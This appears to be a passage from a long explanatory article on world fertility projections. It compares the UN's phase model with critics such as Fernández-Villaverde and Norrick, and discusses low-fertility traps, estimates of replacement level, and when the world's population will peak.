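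For each country still in phase II, UN demographers simulate 2,000 possible fertility paths. Some leave phase II early, at a high fertility level, and others leave late, at a low one. The "medium" projection that newspapers quote is the average of all 2,000 paths, so it looks much smoother than any real country's fertility.

### What UN demographers estimate and what they assume

The model uses data to estimate the speed of decline at each fertility level, the size of the disturbances and, for countries already in phase III, the long-run level. It is hierarchical, meaning that each country's estimates draw partly on its own record and partly on the pattern across all countries. A country whose decline has barely begun gets most of its projected path from other countries' experience.

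But the model assumes these phases, so every decline in it eventually ends and fertility then stays around a fixed level. In the 2024 edition, the worldwide average of the long-run levels also cannot exceed 2.1, and no simulated path can go below 0.5, according to UN DESA's methodology report.

The lower limit that the demographers set in advance keeps the TFR above zero in every simulation, so the UN projections are not evidence against a fall to zero.

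The choice of countries used to estimate the long-run levels is a more serious weakness. UN demographers count a country as having entered phase III once its five-year average TFR has dropped below 2 and then risen in two successive periods. By 2023, 39 countries and territories had done so, and the long-run levels are estimated only from them. *Probabilistic Projection of Subnational Total Fertility Rates* (2017) points out that a long-run level cannot be estimated for a country that has not reached phase III. Such a country gets a level based on those that have. Because fertility has already begun to recover in those countries, this may bias the projections towards recovery elsewhere.

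The estimated long-run level has fallen as more data arrived. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (2014) describes a version in which only 21 countries had reached phase III, and the long-run level was 2.1 for all of them. In the 2024 edition, the 39 countries have a projected average TFR of 1.62 in 2100, with a 95 percent interval from 1.33 to 1.85.

The medium projection therefore does not forecast that low-fertility countries will return to replacement level. UN DESA puts the chance of a return to 2.1 within thirty years at 0.1 percent for the 24 countries with a TFR below 1.4 and a population already past its peak.

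### Europe since 1990

The best evidence that a steep decline can stop comes from Europe. Fertility there fell in the 1990s to levels rarely seen in peacetime, especially in the south and east, but later rose. Goldstein, Sobotka and Jasilioniene (2009) counted 21 countries worldwide with a TFR below 1.3 in 2003 and only five in 2008. They expected further increases as the tempo effect of later motherhood faded. UN DESA cites their study, among others, in support of the rebound it projects.

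Of the 39 countries and territories in phase III, 31 are in Europe, including Italy, Spain, Russia, Ukraine and almost all of formerly communist central Europe. A line fitted in the 1990s to the TFR of most of these countries would have reached zero long ago. So many declines ended, under such different governments and economies, that it is hard to argue that a rapidly falling TFR has to keep falling.

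The increases often didn't last, though. Norway's TFR fell by more than a quarter between 2009 and 2023 and has since risen slightly, and Germany and Finland are now at about 1.3. UN DESA counts Italy and Spain among the countries with fewer than 1.4 births per woman. In a review of economic theories of fertility, Hannusch and Yum (2026) note that both countries' rates have for several decades been closer to one child per woman than to replacement level.

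Phase III looks even less stable outside Europe. The list includes Japan, China and Macau, all of which have recently had a TFR below 1.2. A country can also meet the UN's test for the end of fertility decline and then see its fertility fall again. Singapore, for example, was one of the 21 countries on the earlier list but is missing from the later one. Its TFR fell from 1.24 a decade ago to 0.87 in 2025, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026).

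The United States did so after a much longer pause. Kearney and Pardue (2026), in *Introduction*, their opening chapter to a collection on American demography, report that the general fertility rate stayed between about 65 and 71 births per 1,000 women for several decades after the baby boom and the drop that followed. It began to fall around 2007 and was 54.6 by 2023. In 2005, there would have been decades of good evidence for a plateau.

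Fertility in rich countries has also fluctuated more than recent news suggests. *Downside of Fertility*, a paper on the Kansas City Federal Reserve's website, compares 12 countries over forty years. Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States have recently had their lowest TFRs of the period. The rate has also declined in the other eight countries, but it was lower earlier in the period.

There is strong evidence that declines stop well above zero, but much weaker evidence that fertility then stays near any particular level. The phase III equation allows for disturbances but always pulls the rate back towards the same *μ*. If the level itself drifts downwards, as it may have done in the Nordic countries since 2010, the model will keep projecting small recoveries that don't happen.

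### The low-fertility trap

One reason why the level might drift is that small families could make small families normal. Lutz and colleagues set out this "low-fertility trap" hypothesis in 2006, with three mechanisms:

- Low fertility leaves fewer potential mothers, so births fall even if the TFR doesn't.
- People who grow up among small families come to want small families themselves.
- In an ageing society, young people's incomes may fall short of the standard of living they grew up with, so they put off having children or have fewer.

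Only the second and third can lower the TFR. UN DESA cites the hypothesis to support its projection that fertility will stay low in the near future where it has shown no sign of rising.

Whether fertility stops falling in such a trap depends on how closely the number of children people want follows the family sizes they see around them. Suppose people in every generation have 0.3 fewer children than they want, because of housing, work or infertility. The first generation wants two. In each later generation, the number people want is a weighted average of two and the family size they grew up around.

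| Weight on the family size people grew up around | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| 0.7 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.34 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.70 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.80 | zero |

In the first two rows, fertility falls for generations and then levels off. It reaches zero only if the weight is at least 0.85, which means people have almost no desire for children independent of what they are used to.

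The evidence for a low-fertility trap is mixed. In Shanghai, the number of children people intended to have nearly halved within 25 years, which is what the trap would produce. In South Korea, the ideal number of children has stayed at about two for decades, even though few people now have that many. Europe's fertility increases after 2000 also count against a strong trap, because some of the countries with the lowest rates had the clearest increases.

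Governments have found it hard to raise fertility for long, which is compatible with a low-fertility trap. Geruso and Spears conclude that no society has used policy to return fertility to replacement level and keep it there. When Romania's government banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get, the total fertility rate rose briefly, but cohort fertility did not change.

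### Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's criticism

*Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) is the most detailed recent challenge to the UN projections. It first circulated in August, and the US National Bureau of Economic Research published it as a working paper in September.

The two economists fitted a single-factor model to fertility data for 236 countries and territories from 1950 to 2023. The model splits each country's fertility into a part that follows a movement common to all countries, more strongly in some than in others, and a part specific to that country. If contraceptive pills spread everywhere at about the same time, for example, the effect would show up mainly in the common part.

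The common part peaked in 1978 and has declined since, but the economists find that the fall is now driven by trends specific to each country. Of these 236 trends, 219 are negative, with "not one leveling off", according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*. The blog itself suggests that the common decline reflects the spread of birth control, which was slow to become truly available.

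If UN demographers are right that declines slow down and stop, some of those 219 trends should be flattening by now. None is, which is a serious problem for the medium projection, particularly for middle-income countries. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, a summary of the paper, gives 2025 TFRs of 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia, 1.35 in Iran and about 1.5 in Brazil and Mexico. Until recently, it was mainly rich countries that had rates this low. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, also find that countries with later transitions went through them much faster.

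But fertility can trend downward over seven decades and still pause for long periods. In the United States it paused for decades, and in many European countries it rose for several years. The downward trend is better evidence that no pause has been permanent than that none has occurred.

The data also end in 2023, when South Korea's annual TFR hit a record low of 0.72. It then rose to about 0.80 in 2025, so one of the most extreme declines in the sample turned around almost as soon as the sample ended. This rise is evidence against extrapolating the Korean trend, but it doesn't yet contradict the economists' broader view, because they expect a small rebound from tempo effects and think East Asia is probably stuck near 1. South Korea would contradict that view if its TFR rose well above 1 and stayed there.

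### No critic projects a fall to zero

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also expect fertility to level off, but at a lower level than the UN projects. In their conclusion, which Sawyer (2026) copied to a mailing list in *New Paper*, they expect fertility to settle near 1 child per woman in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps near 1.5 in northern Europe. They think only very religious societies will sustain 1.8. They add that artificial intelligence or a change in the composition of the population could alter all of this.

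The economists base these levels on their judgements about family life, schools and economic prospects in each region. Extending the 219 negative trends would take all those countries below these levels, so the economists evidently don't treat the trends as forecasts in themselves.

They also attribute low fertility to the pressures of modern life, which would explain small families better than universal childlessness. They argue that because nobody can have half a child, a slight change in circumstances can move a generation from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman.

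Among 100 women with an average of 1.8 children, 10 might have no children, 20 one, 50 two and 20 three. The average drops to 1.3 if half of the women have one child fewer. If many couples are almost undecided about a second or third child, a small rise in the cost of having one could lead them all to decide against it at about the same time. The same reasoning gives little support to a fall from 1.3 to zero, because everyone who strongly wants a child would also have to remain childless.

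Eberstadt and Norrick (2026), in *Will Nothing Stop the Incredible Global Birth Crash?*, are more pessimistic. They see "no hints yet" of how far birth rates will fall or whether they will ever recover, but they give no date for the last birth. Swanson and Tayman's forecast remains unusual among forecasts of extinction in continuing a decline until births stop.

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, also forecasts lower fertility than the UN without approaching zero. Its researchers tie fertility to women's education and access to contraception, which both lower it as they spread. Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future* reports their estimate that more than three quarters of countries will be below replacement by 2050. The Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME coordinates,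 forecasts a world TFR of 1.83 in 2050 and 1.59 in 2100.

UN demographers accept part of this argument. UN DESA says that if girls' education and family planning spread faster than in the past, fertility may fall faster than in the medium projection. The effect should be largest in countries with high fertility. Once nearly all women have schooling and contraception, neither can spread much further, so the IHME approach gives the decline a natural stopping point that a fitted line lacks.

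### Is the world already below replacement?

Estimates of current fertility differ only slightly. For 2026, the UN's medium projection has a world TFR of 2.23, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put it at no more than 2.19. They also use a world replacement level of about 2.2 instead of 2.1, to allow for higher child mortality and, in some countries, a larger share of boys among newborns.

Most of their lower estimate comes from recent birth counts. Aris reports that 37 countries had about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. The world has roughly 132 million births a year, so if the UN is right about all other countries, the world total is about 1.25 percent lower than projected. Reducing the TFR by the same proportion lowers it from 2.23 to 2.20, which is at or very near replacement level.

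Some errors are much larger. In Colombia, the UN estimated 705,000 births, 38 percent more than the 510,000 counted by the national statistics agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *The world’s birthrate may already be below replacement level*.

No one can say in which year global fertility fell below replacement. According to the Washington Examiner, Fernández-Villaverde put the 2024 TFR at 2.18 and replacement at 2.21. An interview in Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* dates the first year below replacement to 2023. The August paper says only that humanity is probably below replacement "as of 2026", and its authors warn that errors in the birth data may exceed the gap of a few hundredths of a child per woman.

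The UN projects that the world total fertility rate (TFR) will drop below 2.1 around 2050, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). That is much later than the estimate that uses a threshold of 2.2, but part of the gap comes from the different thresholds, since the UN's TFR for 2026 is already very close to 2.2, at 2.23.

### When the world's population will peak

The projections differ far more on the population peak than on current fertility. The next table adds IHME's 2020 forecast, along with two earlier UN projections as reported by Voronoi, a site that publishes charts.

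| Projection | Population at peak | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|
| UN, 2019 | still growing at 10.9 billion in 2100 | after 2100 |
| UN, 2022 | 10.4 billion | 2086 |
| UN, 2024, medium | 10.3 billion | 2084 |
| UN, 2024, low fertility | 8.95 billion | 2053 |
| IHME, 2020 | 9.7 billion | 2064 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | about 9 billion | 2056 |

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's peak is close to the one in the UN's low-fertility scenario, which subtracts half a child from the medium TFR. That scenario's world TFR of about 1.34 in 2100 is within the range of long-run levels the two economists expect for different regions, so a fairly ordinary assumption about family size is enough to bring the peak forward by three decades.

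Their date of 2056 is nevertheless earlier than UN demographers consider likely. UN DESA expects the population to peak between the mid-2060s and 2100. If growth stops in 2056, the UN's range will have been too late and too narrow.

Different fertility assumptions produce fairly similar population totals over the first few decades. The IMF article compares projections for 2050 that range from 8.9 billion to just over 10 billion people, with TFRs from 1.61 to 2.59. Because of population momentum, a difference of about one child per woman changes the 2050 population by little more than a billion. For the same reason, the number of people alive in the 2030s will be a poor test of which assumption is right, and the number of births each year will be a better one.

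After the population peaks, the differences between projections keep growing. *Long-term population projections* (2024), which extends cohort-component projections beyond 2100, finds that any stable population size would depend on when fertility starts to rise back towards replacement. If that rise comes a century later, the population will be permanently smaller, even if fertility recovers fully. The UN projections stop at 2100, so they do not show what the stable size would be.

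### How the UN has revised its projections

The UN's medium projection of the world's population in 2100 fell by about 700 million people, or 6 percent, between the 2013 and 2024 assessments. Over the same period, the estimated chance that the population will peak this century rose from around 30 percent to 80 percent.

The 2013 edition projected about 10.9 billion people, 700 million more than the 2024 edition. The 2019 edition's figure was almost exactly the same as the 2013 one, so the whole net reduction came in the two editions after 2019.

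According to UN DESA, the main reason was lower fertility than expected in some of the largest countries, particularly China. Fertility also fell slightly faster than expected in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, including Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda. But it fell more slowly than projected in Ethiopia, Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The rise in the probability from 30 to 80 percent shows how much the earlier figure depended on assumptions about fertility that a decade of births could overturn, and the current figure depends on similar assumptions. The rise does not show that the earlier figure was wrong, since events with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often.

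The UN's projections from before 2000 also overestimated fertility in low-fertility countries. The current model was meant to improve on those methods, and it no longer assumes a general return to 2.1. Even so, recent counts from 37 countries were again lower than projected. The next edition will probably have to lower its starting point for many of these countries, which alone would reduce the projected population for 2100.

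### Has the model beaten simple extrapolation?

In 2018, Bohk-Ewald and colleagues compared how well 20 major methods predicted the cohort fertility of women who were still partway through their childbearing years. UN DESA reports that its general approach was one of the four best. However, the test covered a shorter horizon than the UN's projections to 2100.

That result is weaker support for complex models than it sounds, because *Forecast accuracy hardly improves with method complexity when completing cohort fertility* found that complexity added little accuracy. It is also much easier to complete the record of women who have already had some of their children than to forecast the families of women not yet born. The test therefore supports using the method for a decade or two, but has little bearing on the TFR in 2100.

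UN demographers have used the current model only since 2010, so nobody can yet test it over fifty or seventy-five years. But simple formulas can be tested by fitting them to the world's fertility up to 1990 and comparing their forecasts with what has happened since.

The world TFR was about 5.0 in 1950, according to the IMF article, and 3.31 in 1990, according to UN DESA. Basten and colleagues put it at 4.9 in the 1960s, used here as the 1965 value. The table compares the actual 2024 TFR of 2.25 with the results of extending a straight line and a constant-percentage decline from each starting date through 1990.

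| Fitted to | Straight line, 2024 | Constant percentage, 2024 | Line reaches zero in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 and 1990 | 1.87 | 2.33 | 2068 |
| 1965 and 1990 | 1.15 | 1.94 | 2042 |

The constant-percentage curve fitted from 1950 was only 0.08 children per woman too high after 34 years, a good forecast from just two numbers and a formula. The same curve fitted from 1965 was 0.31 too low. Both straight lines were also too low, one by more than a child per woman. A forecaster in 1990 could therefore have been nearly right or badly wrong depending on the starting year, with no obvious way to tell which.

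Extending the more recent decline gives an even wider range. The world TFR fell from 3.31 in 1990 to 2.25 in 2024, or by about 0.031 a year. A straight line at that pace reaches zero in 2096. A curve that falls by the same percentage each year reaches 0.95 in 2100, and the UN's medium projection for that year is 1.84.

The slowdown is some evidence for the UN's S-shaped decline. Between 1965 and 1990 the world TFR fell by about 0.064 a year, twice as fast as it has since. The double logistic function produces such a change in pace, whereas a straight line assumes a constant rate of decline.

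But the decline in the world's average fertility can slow even if it doesn't slow in any country. Africa has much higher fertility than other continents, and its share of the world's population is expected to grow from 19 percent in 2025 to 26 percent in 2050, according to the IMF article. Suppose African women had 4 children each and all other women had 1.85, and that Africa's share of mothers matched its share of the population. The world average would then rise from 2.26 in 2025 to 2.41 in 2050, even though fertility stayed the same both in Africa and elsewhere.

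Part of the apparent levelling off may therefore come from the growing weight of high-fertility countries in the world average. This could explain why the world's TFR is falling more slowly even though Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that fertility is still declining in individual countries. The slowdown would then be temporary, because African fertility is falling too.
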